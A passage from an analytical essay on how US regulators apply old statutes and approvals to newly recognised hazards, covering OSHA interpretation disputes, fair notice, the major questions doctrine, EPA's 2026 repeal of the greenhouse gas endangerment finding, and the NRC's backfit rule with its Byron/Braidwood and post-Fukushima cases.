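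Public comment does not always produce impartial information. Breger and Sapper note in their history of OSHA's rules that dominant firms have sometimes favoured detailed standards because such standards keep out newcomers. Still, an agency that hears from self-interested firms in public and has to answer them in writing is probably better informed than an inspector who hears from nobody.

### When an interpretation becomes a rule

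Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that wants to make a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, accept written comments, consider them, explain its decision and wait at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. OSHA's own statute adds a public hearing if an objector asks for one. The 1946 Act exempts interpretations, in which an agency states what it thinks existing law means. An interpretation does not have the force of law, so if a firm ignores it, the agency must still prove that the firm broke the statute or rule being interpreted.

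In *American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (1993), the D.C. Circuit listed several signs that a document an agency calls an interpretation is really a rule. Two of them are that the agency would have no adequate legal basis for enforcement without the document, and that the document effectively amends an earlier rule. The mining agency's regulations already required mine operators to report any diagnosis of an occupational illness. The agency then sent letters stating that a chest X-ray above a certain score counted as a diagnosis of the lung disease that dust causes. The court accepted the letters as interpretation because the duty to report a diagnosis already existed and the agency had only explained what counted as one.

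The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, reached the opposite result in *Hoctor v. United States Department of Agriculture* (1996). Patrick Hoctor kept lions and tigers on a farm in Indiana. The regulation required structures strong enough to contain the animals, and he had built a six-foot perimeter fence at the suggestion of a department vet. The department later told its inspectors, in an internal memorandum, that fences around dangerous animals had to be at least eight feet high, and it penalised him. Judge Richard Posner accepted that eight feet might be a sensible height, but he reasoned that the department could not have arrived at eight feet, rather than seven and a half or nine, just by interpreting a duty to contain the animals. Because the department had chosen a number, it should have proposed it and asked for comments.

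If federal law applied to the warehouse, an inspector could rely on the first decision to argue that the old sprinklers were not suitable for batteries. Requiring two metres between racks and no more than 500 batteries would look much more like requiring Hoctor's fence. The judge who let the Department of Agriculture test ground beef for *E. coli* without prior comment faced the easier kind of question, whether a particular contaminant made meat injurious.

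A regulator may also want to replace its own earlier interpretation. From 1997 the D.C. Circuit required agencies to invite comment before they significantly changed a settled interpretation of a regulation. The Supreme Court rejected this requirement in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), which concerned whether mortgage loan officers could claim overtime pay. The Labor Department had told employers in 2006 that they could not, and reversed itself in 2010. The Court held that since an agency needs no public comment to issue an interpretation, it needs none to change it. A new interpretation is therefore not in itself a new rule, but it becomes one if the old text cannot support it, because the agency is then amending the text.

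OSHA had faced this problem with the rule in the insulation case. The original version required protective equipment where conditions were hazardous "and" where another of OSHA's construction rules indicated the need for it. In December 1972 OSHA replaced "and" with "or" without rulemaking, calling the change non-substantive. Read literally, the new wording required protective equipment wherever conditions were hazardous, which was a much wider duty. One member of OSHRC considered the change invalid. His two colleagues gave the new version the same meaning as the old one because OSHA had claimed to change nothing of substance. The company did not raise the point on appeal, so the Fifth Circuit did not decide it.

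### Fair notice

Even if an agency has read its rule correctly, it may be unfair to punish a firm that could not have guessed the reading. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), General Electric was disposing of old transformers that contained PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. The rules of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let it drain a transformer, rinse it with solvent and send it to a landfill if it burned the contaminated liquid. General Electric first distilled the used solvent, then burned the part that contained the PCBs and reused the rest. EPA decided that the rules did not permit distillation and fined the company $25,000.

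The D.C. Circuit accepted EPA's reading of its rules but still cancelled General Electric's fine. The court asked whether a firm acting in good faith could have identified the agency's requirement with "ascertainable certainty" from the rules and the agency's other public statements. General Electric could not have done so, because the text was unclear and different parts of EPA had disagreed about what it meant.

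The judges added that an agency can often give fair notice by telling a firm what it must do before penalising it. After a letter about gas detectors, the warehouse distributor could therefore no longer claim surprise, but the letter would not settle whether the code could support the demand.

The Supreme Court gave fair notice more weight in *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012). Federal law exempts travelling salespeople from overtime pay, and drug companies had for decades treated the representatives who visit doctors as exempt. The Labor Department had never brought a case against them over it. In 2009 it began arguing, in briefs filed in other people's lawsuits, that the representatives were not salespeople because they sold nothing to the doctors. Courts at the time usually accepted an agency's reading of its own unclear regulations. The Court refused to do so, by five votes to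 four, because the department's reading could have made the industry liable for large sums over conduct that predated any announcement of it. The majority interpreted the law itself and ruled for the company.

The agency's long inaction thus helped the drug companies, whereas OSHRC had told General Dynamics that it could not rely on OSHA's earlier failure to cite it. The cases are compatible because General Dynamics had seen its own workers collapse, while the drug companies had no sign that they might be breaking the law until the department put forward its theory.

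Unclear rules also hurt agencies. In an article on environmental enforcement, Mintz (2016) argued that courts had rejected too many of EPA's new regulations for failing to give fair notice. He added that ambiguity could prevent enforcement altogether or weaken the agency staff's position in settlement negotiations. EPA's budget and staffing were at historic lows, so it could not easily afford to lose cases it had already paid to investigate.

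Breger and Sapper extend the complaint from individual cases to the way OSHA writes rules. Breger had been the Labor Department's chief lawyer, and Sapper had been deputy general counsel at OSHRC before joining a law firm that represents employers. The statute requires OSHA to express its standards, whenever practicable, in terms of objective criteria and the performance it wants. Breger and Sapper contend that many of the rules OSHA calls performance standards have no objective criterion, only a word such as "adequate" or "reasonable". They say that OSHA, while making a rule, promises employers flexibility in how to comply, but that its lawyers often forget the promise when enforcing the rule and insist on the method they consider adequate. That leaves employers without the certainty of a specific standard or the freedom of a performance standard.

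This is a strong criticism of rules whose only test is an adjective, but it is less useful for a hazard nobody has yet measured. An agency needs data to set an objective criterion, and it may not have any soon after a hazard is discovered. Breger and Sapper conclude that specific standards may be the better choice in some situations. Specific standards also have drawbacks. In 1972 OSHA required the top of a fire extinguisher to be no more than five feet above the floor if the extinguisher weighed up to 40 pounds, and no more than three and a half feet if it weighed more. Critics thought this was far too detailed and called it a "Mickey Mouse" standard.

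### Questions too big for an old statute

One of the rules that Breger and Sapper criticise requires employers to lock machinery off during repairs. It also led to a dispute over how much power Congress can give an agency, which the D.C. Circuit decided in *International Union, UAW v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1991). OSHA had applied the requirement to almost all equipment in almost all industries. It claimed that once it had found a significant risk from an ordinary safety hazard, it could require nothing, precautions that brought an industry close to ruin, or anything in between. The court found this reading of the statute unreasonable because Congress may not delegate its lawmaking power without some principle to guide the agency. It sent the rule back for OSHA to explain a narrower view of its powers, and upheld the rule three years later after OSHA had done so.

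OSHA had made the lockout rule with full public comment, so the objection was entirely about authority. In the same decision, the judges remarked that OSHA's emergency power probably covered only new hazards or materials newly found to be dangerous. That reading helps a regulator facing something new, because it would mean Congress expected surprises and gave OSHA temporary rules to deal with them.

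The major questions doctrine, which OSHA cited in 2025 when it proposed to narrow the general duty, grew out of similar worries and has become stricter over time. Postell writes in *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?* that courts at first used a question's importance mainly as a reason to defer less to an agency's reading of a statute. In a group of recent cases, the Supreme Court has instead required clear evidence that Congress meant the agency to have the power it claims. Postell counts the 1980 benzene decision as an early example of the stricter approach.

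One of those recent cases concerned the vaccination rule that OSHA issued in November 2021. It required employers with at least 100 employees to make them either get vaccinated against COVID-19 or wear masks and take weekly tests. The rule covered about two-thirds of the private sector, and the government expected it to reach 84 million workers, according to SCOTUSblog. The Supreme Court heard argument on 7 January 2022 and ruled six days later in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022). Six justices found that the challengers would probably win and suspended the rule. OSHA withdrew it within two weeks.

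The majority accepted that the virus was dangerous and that people caught it at work, but objected that they also caught it at home, at school and at sporting events. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2022) reports that the majority refused to let OSHA regulate "the hazards of daily life" merely because most Americans have jobs and face the same risks while working. The majority also found it telling that OSHA had never made a rule of this kind in half a century. They left room for narrower rules, such as ones covering researchers who handle the virus or especially crowded workplaces. The three dissenting justices replied that the virus was plainly a new hazard under the statute, and that OSHA has always regulated dangers, such as fire, that also exist outside work.

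Six months later, the Court applied the doctrine to climate policy in *West Virginia v. EPA*. The Clean Air Act lets EPA set limits for existing power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". For decades EPA had taken this to mean equipment and practices that make an individual plant cleaner. In 2015 it counted shifting generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power as part of the system, and projected that coal's share of American electricity would fall from 38 per cent in 2014 to 27 per cent in 2030. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that EPA had claimed to find an "unheralded power" in a "long-extant statute", and that it lacked the clear authorisation from Congress it needed.

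This reasoning is a serious obstacle for any regulator applying an old law to a new hazard. The Court counted both the statute's age and the novelty of its use against EPA, although any use of a statute against a newly recognised hazard is new in some way. Justice Elena Kagan argued similarly in dissent that legislators know they cannot foresee everything, so they give expert agencies broad powers to deal with significant problems as they arise. Spence (2022), in *Naïve Administrative Law*, predicted that if the Court fully embraced the doctrine, regulators would probably be unable to cut greenhouse gases from the energy sector under their existing statutes.

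The Supreme Court reserves the major questions doctrine for extraordinary cases, and a requirement to install gas detectors in battery warehouses would be very unlikely to qualify. The doctrine mainly affects regulators that want to use an old statute to regulate a whole economy.

In 2024 the Court changed who interprets unclear statutes in ordinary cases as well. Under its 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a dispute over whether a 1976 fisheries law let a federal agency make herring boats pay for the observers it put on board. Judges must now find the best reading themselves. They may still learn from the agency's view, and they give it more weight if the agency formed it when the law was new and has kept to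 it since. If Congress has left a matter to the agency's discretion, for example by telling it to do what is "appropriate", judges check that the agency has stayed within the limits of that discretion.

An agency that changes its reading because of a new hazard therefore starts at a disadvantage, since its view is neither long-standing nor consistent. It is better placed if it reinterprets one of its own regulations. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), judges can still defer to the agency's new reading if the regulation remains truly ambiguous after they have tried to resolve its meaning and the reading does not take firms by surprise.

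### Old words and later problems

Judges have sometimes accepted that a legislature chose broad words to cover things it had not thought of. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, gives the example of the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899, which forbade people to throw "any refuse matter" into navigable waters. For about two-thirds of a century the Act kept rivers clear for ships, as its drafters presumably expected. In 1966 the Supreme Court applied it to aviation fuel that had escaped into a Florida river. Four years later President Nixon used it to set up a permit scheme for industrial pollution, which Congress replaced with the Clean Water Act in 1972. In that instance, at least, using an old law for a new purpose did not stop Congress from writing a better one.

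The strongest authority for this approach is the Supreme Court's *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). Private groups had asked EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars under a section of the Clean Air Act. That section requires standards for any air pollutant that, in the EPA Administrator's judgement, contributes to air pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". EPA refused, saying that greenhouse gases were not air pollutants under the Act and that regulating them would be unwise even if they were.

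Five justices disagreed, because the Act defined an air pollutant to cover any physical or chemical substance that enters the air, including carbon dioxide. Justice John Paul Stevens accepted that the legislators who wrote the section may not have known that burning fossil fuels could warm the planet. But he concluded that they knew new circumstances and scientific developments would soon make a rigid law obsolete, and that they chose broad language to "forestall such obsolescence". EPA could refuse to act only for reasons found in the statute, such as a judgement that the gases did not endanger anyone. Four justices dissented, partly because they thought the Court should have deferred to EPA's reading of the Act.

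Freeman and Spence (2014), in *Old Statutes, New Problems*, defend agencies that adapt old laws to new problems. They argue that Congress had become too divided to update statutes as it once had, so somebody else had to decide how those statutes applied to new facts. They studied how EPA used the Clean Air Act against climate change and how the federal energy regulator adapted a 1935 statute to modern electricity markets. Both agencies acted openly, usually by publishing proposals and asking for comments, and both held back where their legal basis was weak. The Fish and Wildlife Service declined to use the Endangered Species Act against greenhouse gases, which would have required connecting a particular oil well's emissions to the melting ice that threatens polar bears.

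Freeman and Spence do not object to public comment, but they dispute the claim that democracy always requires a new law. Critics say that judges should read old statutes narrowly, to force elected legislators to decide. Freeman and Spence answer that an earlier Congress was elected too, and that it put the agency in charge of the statute. The current Congress has no better claim to say what the old words mean unless it passes a new law. When a lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in 2012 that Congress would surely respond if his side won, Judge David Sentelle replied that sentences beginning like that were not very convincing.

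The Regulatory Review's *Institutional Gridlock* (2020) starts from the same paralysis but concludes that Congress should be reformed so that it can legislate again. It cites EPA's climate rules and the Federal Communications Commission's open internet rules as cases in which agencies used statutes in ways that the legislators who wrote them had not envisaged. Reforming Congress would be preferable if it happened, but a regulator facing a hazard cannot wait for that reform.

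After the *Massachusetts* decision, EPA found in December 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that new vehicles contribute to the problem. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to regulate once it makes such a finding, and limits on vehicles began with model year 2012. Freeman and Spence expected changes of this kind to be hard to undo because firms would already have invested based on them.

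EPA withdrew the finding in February 2026, a little over sixteen years after making it, along with all the vehicle limits that rested on it. It had first proposed the repeal and taken comments. *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), which took effect on 20 April, is based on EPA's reading of the law rather than a new judgement about climate science. EPA now reads "air pollution" in this section to mean pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It also argues, quoting both *West Virginia* and *Loper Bright*, that climate policy is a major question that Congress never clearly gave it the power to decide. In its view, the *Massachusetts* decision never obliged it to start regulating.

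The argument about consent has some support. Congress has funded climate research since the late 1970s but did not direct agencies to make rules reducing greenhouse gases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act*. But the Supreme Court held in 2007 that the Clean Air Act's wording covers these gases, and under *Loper Bright* courts owe EPA's new reading no more deference than its old one. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) analyses the weak points in EPA's legal case.

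EPA separately argues that the limits are futile. It estimates that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would lower global temperature by about 0.037°C in 2100, less than the normal variation in measurements. But the same argument would apply to almost any single source of a worldwide problem. In 2009 EPA said that each contributor must do its part even if its share is small, and the *Massachusetts* majority had observed that agencies seldom solve enormous problems in one step.

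On 17 September 2026 EPA removed many of its 2024 limits on power plants, mostly on technical and economic grounds. The same day it proposed to withdraw the findings behind the remaining limits, using reasoning from the vehicle repeal (The National Law Review, *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules*, 2026). Challenges to the vehicle repeal are before the D.C. Circuit. On 5 October a panel refused to suspend the repeal while a group of young people pursue their case, so it remains in force for now (Lotshaw, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Nix Of GHG Endangerment Finding*, 2026).

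The judges' reasons will matter as much as who wins. If they uphold the repeal only because the limits would achieve too little, a later administration could gather new evidence and try again. If they agree that the Act does not cover climate change at all, no later administration could restore the limits under that section on its own, and regulating greenhouse gases from cars would require a new law.

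## The case for allowing new controls that pass a set test: nuclear plants

Firms that object to general duties want to know what a regulator may later demand, while supporters want protection to keep improving after an agency finishes a rule. A compromise is to let the regulator add controls to something it has already approved, but only if each new control passes a test published in advance. The most developed example is the backfit rule of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors and sets their safety requirements.

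A reactor's owner spends billions of dollars on a design that the NRC has approved and needs decades of operation to earn the money back. In that time engineers are bound to learn things the designers did not know. Few companies would build a plant if the NRC could change its requirements whenever it liked, but if it could never change them, it would have to leave newly found dangers in place. An NRC panel recounted in 2016 that the agency adopted its first backfit rule in 1970, came to think it deficient, rewrote it in 1985 and revised it again in 1988 after losing a court case.

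### How the rule works

The current text of *Backfitting* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, defines a backfit as a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new or amended regulation, or from a new or changed staff interpretation. The change counts only if the NRC makes it after a cut-off date, which for a plant with an operating licence is the date the NRC issued the licence.

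Because the definition includes interpretations, the NRC can't avoid the test by reinterpreting old wording. Courts elsewhere try to catch this by asking whether an interpretation is really a rule. The definition also includes regulations that have gone through full public comment. For employers who object to the general duty, a proper rulemaking is usually enough to justify a new demand, but at an approved reactor the NRC must also show that the change is worth making there.

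To require a backfit under this test, the NRC prepares a systematic, documented analysis. It must find that the backfit would substantially increase the overall protection of public health and safety, or of national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at that plant. The analysis covers the change in risk to the public from an accidental release, the radiation dose to workers, and the costs of installation, upkeep, and shutting the plant down to do the work. It also covers the plant's age and design and the burden on NRC staff. The rule sets no numerical threshold for "substantial" or "justified".

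The NRC must also consider whether the backfit would make the plant more complicated to run. Extra equipment gives operators more to maintain and more ways to make a mistake, so a change meant to improve safety can reduce it.

The NRC does not have to apply this test in three situations:

1. *Compliance.* The change is necessary to bring the plant into line with its licence, the NRC's rules and orders, or the owner's written commitments.
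2. *Adequate protection.* The change is necessary to ensure that the plant adequately protects the public.
3. *Redefinition.* The NRC is defining, or redefining, how much protection counts as adequate.

To use an exception, the NRC must explain in writing the purpose of the change and why the exception applies. If the danger is urgent, it can order the change first and write the explanation afterwards. When a change is necessary for adequate protection, the rule requires the NRC to order it.

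### Why cost drops out

The exceptions for adequate protection took their present form because of a lawsuit. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that campaigns on nuclear safety, challenged the 1985 version of the rule. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit struck down the whole rule because the NRC could have read it as permission to consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required.

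The court found two separate powers in the Atomic Energy Act. Under the first, the court held, the NRC must ensure that every plant adequately protects the public, without considering cost. Under the second, the NRC may require more safety than that, and may consider whether the extra safety is worth the money. Congress had permitted private companies to run reactors on condition that the reactors were adequately safe, so a company that cannot afford adequate safety has no right to a lower standard.

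The NRC changed only what the court had objected to, and in 1989 the same court upheld the new version. But adequate protection does not mean zero risk, and neither the Act nor the backfit rule defines it with a number. The NRC generally presumes that a plant is adequately safe if it obeys NRC regulations. A newly recognised hazard calls that presumption into question because the regulations did not account for it. The commissioners then have to judge whether the plant is still adequately safe. Cost may decide whether they require a new control only if the plant is adequately safe without it.

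### A flood wall with and without an exception

Suppose a plant beside a river has 30 years left to run. Its licence requires a wall that keeps out floods of up to six metres, and the plant has such a wall. Geologists then find sediment showing that the river has risen to seven metres several times in the past few thousand years. A flood that high would disable the pumps that cool the reactor.

The NRC's analysts estimate that flooding has a 4 in 100,000 chance each year of causing core damage at the plant, meaning the fuel overheats and begins to melt. A higher wall would cut that chance to 1 in 100,000. The analysts estimate that such an accident would cost the public and the owner an average of $20 billion in total. The plant and these figures are invented.

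The wall removes a risk of 3 in 100,000 a year, or 9 in 10,000 over 30 years. Multiplied by $20 billion, that is a benefit of $18 million. The wall would cost $32 million: $22 million to build, $6 million to maintain, and $4 million in electricity sales the owner would lose during the work. Even if the NRC regards the reduction in risk as substantial, it can't require the wall, because the benefit does not justify the cost. Analysts usually give less weight to benefits in later years, which would widen the gap.

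A cheaper measure might pass the test. If portable pumps kept on high ground cost the owner $3 million and lowered the risk from 4 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, they would be worth $6 million, twice their cost.

The result also depends on the estimate of the risk. If the risk from floods is really twice what the analysts think, both with the present wall and with the higher one, the higher wall is worth $36 million and passes. Estimates for floods older than any written record can easily be wrong by more than a factor of two. Cost tests for newly recognised hazards generally have this weakness, because the risk is most uncertain when the evidence is new.

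Under the compliance exception, the NRC can order a plant to meet its licence without comparing costs and benefits. Suppose a plant's licence requires a six-metre flood wall, but a survey finds that the wall is only five and a half metres high because the builder misread a drawing. The NRC could use the exception to make the owner raise the wall to six metres but no higher, which would not protect the plant from a seven-metre flood.

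If the NRC instead finds that a plant exposed to seven-metre floods does not adequately protect the public, it must require a remedy, even at ten times the price. The owner can ordinarily choose the method, such as a higher wall or watertight doors around the pumps. If the NRC has to prescribe one, it may consider cost, as long as the method achieves adequate protection. The NRC could also redefine adequate protection to require that every plant withstand floods calculated by current methods. The owner would then have to act even though the plant met the earlier definition.

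### The valves at Byron and Braidwood

Using an exception saves a regulator a good deal of work, so owners and the NRC argue about what the exceptions cover. The best documented dispute concerned Byron and Braidwood, two nuclear stations in Illinois with two reactors each, which Exelon then operated.

The engineers were considering what would happen if the emergency cooling pumps started by mistake while a reactor was running. The pumps would push water into the cooling system until it filled the pressuriser, a tank where a cushion of steam above the water normally controls the pressure. Safety valves designed to release steam would then release water. If one stuck open, the reactor would lose coolant through it, turning a minor fault into a more serious accident. In its safety analysis for the plants, Exelon had stated that faults of this moderate frequency would not turn into more serious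 ones.

The NRC had accepted Exelon's analysis of this sequence twice, in 2001 when the company wanted to raise the reactors' power and in 2004 when it wanted to change a valve setting. Its reviewers relied on tests that the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body, did after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in which a valve that stuck open had also drained coolant from the reactor. While considering Exelon's 2011 request for a further increase in power, the staff decided that nobody had shown the valves could cope with water.

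On 9 October 2015 the NRC told Exelon that the plants did not comply with several of its general design criteria or with their own safety analysis. The agency admitted that its position had changed and that this was a backfit, but invoked the compliance exception and did not analyse the cost.

Exelon appealed on 8 December to the director of the office that had issued the backfit. It relied on the NRC's explanation, when it made the 1985 rule, that the compliance exception was for owners who had failed to meet "known and established standards of the Commission" because of an omission or a mistake of fact. A new or modified interpretation of the requirements did not qualify. The director appointed a panel, which heard Exelon at a public meeting in March 2016, and he rejected the appeal on 3 May. In his view, the established standard was that minor faults must not become serious ones, and the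 mistake of fact was that earlier reviewers had thought the valves were qualified to release water.

Exelon appealed to Victor McCree, the NRC's most senior staff official. In its *Appeal of Imposition of Backfit Regarding Compliance with 10 CFR § 50.34(b)* (2016), dated 2 June, the company replied that the real issue was how an owner shows that a valve can release water and close again. The documents the staff cited on that question were issued after the approvals and were only guidance. Exelon argued that if the NRC could call its own change of mind a mistake of fact, the exception would defeat the rule.

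McCree appointed a new panel, which reported in August. According to a working draft of its report to the NRC, the panel agreed with the staff that both plants had an established standard that a minor fault must not become a serious one. But that standard did not settle whether a valve would stick. Under the standard for that question in 2001 and 2004, reviewers did not have to assume a failure if well-informed engineering judgement made it sufficiently unlikely.

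The panel then considered whether the earlier reviewers had made a mistake. The reviewers had studied the tests and consulted the agency's most knowledgeable expert on these valves, and the panel found no sign that they had believed the valves were formally certified for water. The staff first demanded certification under the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code in the 2015 backfit, so the plants had met the standard that applied when the NRC approved them. The panel thought the new position was well-intentioned and might add to the safety margin, but a 2015 interpretation could not show that Exelon had broken a standard known in 2001.

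The panel had also asked the NRC's research office how much the backfit would improve safety. The office estimated that even a perfect fix would reduce the frequency of core damage by at most 1.5 in 10 million a year. At the invented accident cost for the river plant, that reduction would be worth about $90,000 per reactor over 30 years, so the staff would have found the ordinary test very hard to pass. The panel left them free to try it, and cautioned that calculated risk was not the only measure of safety, since stopping minor faults from growing is a layer of defence.

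McCree granted the appeal on 15 September 2016 (NRC, *Response to Exelon Appeal of Backfit Imposed on Braidwood and Byron Stations*, 2016). The law firm Morgan Lewis told its clients that he had repeatedly acknowledged the technical issues but decided only whether the staff met the conditions for using the exception. It advised that the wording of the rule may matter more than the engineering in a backfit appeal.

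*Comment on FR Doc # 2020-06081* (Miranda, 2020) gives the losing side's account. Its author, Samuel Miranda, wrote the backfit at the NRC before he retired in 2014. He says the staff later went back to the test data, in September 2017, and reported that they had "no confidence" in the premise behind McCree's decision. He adds that between 1997 and 2004 the owners of five other reactors dealt with the same problem by upgrading a different set of relief valves, which he says was faster and cheaper than Exelon's appeals.

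Miranda was defending his own work, but his account is consistent with the panel's legal reasoning. The panel had asked what the NRC required in 2001, while the staff later asked whether the valves would close. If the test data were worse than the 2001 reviewers believed, the NRC might have had a true mistake of fact to rely on, but it would have needed to prove the mistake rather than point to a missing certificate. The compliance exception is generally a poor way to deal with a newly recognised hazard, because a plant can fully meet an old standard and still be exposed to the hazard.

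### After Fukushima

The exceptions for adequate protection suit new hazards better, and the NRC relied on them after Fukushima. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Japanese plant's connection to the electricity grid, and a tsunami higher than its defences flooded most of the backup generators. Three reactors melted down. Engineers had also designed American plants for the worst floods and earthquakes they thought credible at the time, in most cases decades earlier.

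The NRC issued three orders on 12 March 2012, a year after the Fukushima tsunami. One required every plant to have equipment such as portable pumps and generators, and plans for using it, so that operators could keep the fuel cool after a natural disaster worse than the plant was built for. Another required reliable vents at boiling water reactors with containments like Fukushima's, so that operators could release pressure before the containment failed. The third required reliable water-level gauges in spent fuel pools.

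The NRC did not think an accident like Fukushima's was likely in the United States, and it let the plants keep running while they made the changes, in most cases until the end of 2016. It still treated the portable equipment and the vents as matters of adequate protection, so it did not have to show that they were worth their cost. It did not consider the gauges necessary for adequate protection, but instead of applying the cost test, the commissioners exempted the order requiring them from the backfit rule. The rule's text lists three exceptions, and this was not one of them. The power to waive its own test helped the NRC act quickly, though a plant owner might reasonably ask what the test is for if the agency can set it aside.

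The ordinary test had more influence on later decisions. In 2012 the NRC's staff recommended that the reactors with vents should also have filters, to catch radioactive material if operators had to vent after the fuel had melted. The benefits the staff could calculate were smaller than the cost, so they also relied on benefits they could not put into figures, such as a stronger last layer of defence. In 2013 the commissioners required vents that would work after core damage but not filters, and asked the staff to develop a rule on filtering. The commissioners cancelled that rule in 2015.

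The commissioners also had to decide how far plants should prepare for floods and earthquakes larger than their original designers had expected. In 2012 the NRC had told owners to recalculate both hazards with current data and methods, and at many sites the new figures exceeded the old ones. Asking for calculations is not a backfit, since it changes nothing at the plant, but requiring changes based on the results can be. The staff drafted a rule that would have made the 2012 requirements permanent and required owners to protect the emergency equipment against the recalculated hazards.

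In January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to make the 2012 requirements permanent and to drop the part about recalculated hazards. The majority did not accept that every plant needed that part for adequate protection, and preferred to let the staff consider further measures site by site. The two dissenting commissioners, Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns, objected that owners could keep preparing for hazards using estimates the NRC knew were out of date. Both sides had the same calculations but disagreed about whether a hazard larger than the designers assumed leaves a plant without adequate protection, which the backfit rule does not settle.

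### Stability and its price

The industry's first argument for the test is that companies rely on the NRC's past approvals. Exelon had twice submitted its analysis to the NRC and won approval both times, and it objected when the NRC said years later that it had never complied. A company deciding whether to build a reactor has to guess how often this will happen over the plant's life. A published test leaves some uncertainty, but it requires the NRC to give written reasons before it changes a plant's requirements.

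The industry can also defend the test on safety grounds. An owner has a limited number of engineers and can do some work only while the reactor is shut down, so a backfit with a tiny benefit can delay one with a large benefit. The rule therefore tells the NRC to consider how a backfit fits with the agency's other demands on the plant. The research office's estimate for Byron and Braidwood supports this argument, because if it is even roughly right, the engineers' time was probably better spent on other work.

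Critics reply that the test makes the regulator prove its case when it knows least. A severe accident is very rare at any one plant, so multiplying its cost by its probability usually gives a figure too small to justify new construction. The filters are their best example. The adequate protection exception is meant to cover serious dangers that the calculation undervalues, but a majority of commissioners must agree to use it, and the 2019 vote showed how close that decision can be.

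Miranda objects to the NRC bringing cost and safety significance into the compliance exception, not to the cost test itself. He thinks an owner that has departed from a requirement should correct the error whatever it costs. He also objected that the NRC had cut the number of its offices responsible for backfits from ten to two, which could mean that fewer people look for problems.

The draft guidance Miranda was commenting on also dealt with what the NRC calls forward fits, in which an owner asks for something, such as permission to raise a reactor's power, and the staff will agree only if the owner also accepts a new requirement. The backfit rule does not cover forward fits, but the NRC's internal policy limits them. The staff must show that the new requirement is directly connected with the owner's request and essential to deciding whether the request is acceptable. Miranda argued that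 the NRC had no authority to give owners a right to appeal forward fits, because it had never made a regulation about them. In his view, an owner who dislikes a condition can withdraw the request.

Some of these objections can be met without abolishing the test. The rule lets the NRC impose an interim backfit if it can justify one, so it could require something cheap, like the river plant's portable pumps, while it studies the hazard. The uncertainty over the risk would then matter less, because a cheap measure needs only a small benefit to justify it.

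### The 2026 proposals

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, in Executive Order 14300, to revise its regulations wholesale and to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding changes to a reactor's design once construction is under way. The NRC has since proposed two large rules that bear on backfits, but by early December 2026 neither had changed the test for operating plants, which still includes the substantial increase in protection, the cost comparison and the three exceptions.

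The NRC published the first proposal in July 2026. NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* describes new thresholds under Parts 52 and 53 of the agency's regulations, which apply to reactors that use a design the NRC has certified in advance or that are built in a factory under a manufacturing licence. Most operating American reactors hold licences under the older Part 50, which contains the backfit rule. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC would no longer be able to order a change to a certified design in order to make reactors more alike. That reason for ordering changes has little to do with new hazards.

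The July proposal would give owners more freedom to modify their plants by letting them use numerical risk estimates to show that a change adds no more than minimal risk and so needs no prior approval. In the announcement, NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the proposal "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" (NRC, 2026). On the same day, the NRC proposed to drop its requirement that owners keep radiation doses as low as is reasonably achievable, and to rely instead on numerical limits and graded controls. The current requirement resembles a general duty because it can become stricter as methods of reducing exposure improve. Officials objected to it partly because it was open-ended.

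The second proposal, of 11 September, may matter more to existing plants. According to Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, it includes a provision to "update how the NRC establishes new or revised requirements for existing facilities", which is the subject of the backfit rule. Hale does not describe the new wording, and a change to the procedure would have much less effect than a change to what counts as substantial or to the exceptions. Either way, the NRC could not bring cost into the definition of adequate protection, because the 1987 decision rests on the Atomic Energy Act, which only Congress can amend.

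The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which takes its dates from the NRC, listed 26 February 2027 for the final July rule and 31 March 2027 for the final September rule. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026) supports the aim of a faster and more consistent NRC but warns that the revisions must not damage public confidence in the agency's independence.

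Staffing could affect backfits even if the wording stays the same. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high departures from the agency and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most senior and experienced. The NRC needs experienced engineers to write the analysis required for every backfit outside the exceptions. With fewer of them, it would probably require fewer changes at existing plants.

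## Reopening approvals of medicines, pesticides and aircraft

Under the backfit rule, the NRC must show that a change to a reactor is worth making. Regulators of medicines, pesticides and aircraft also reopen approvals, but their disputes with companies are more often about what has changed since the approval.

In the warehouse example, the inspector has a new fact if a laboratory discovers that a damaged battery pack gives off flammable gas. If fire engineers start burning whole pallets instead of testing single cells, they have a new method of assessment, which may or may not turn up new facts. If the city council stops accepting a chance of fire that it used to accept, its tolerance for risk has changed, although nobody has learned anything new about batteries.

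### Slimming pills and a medical consensus

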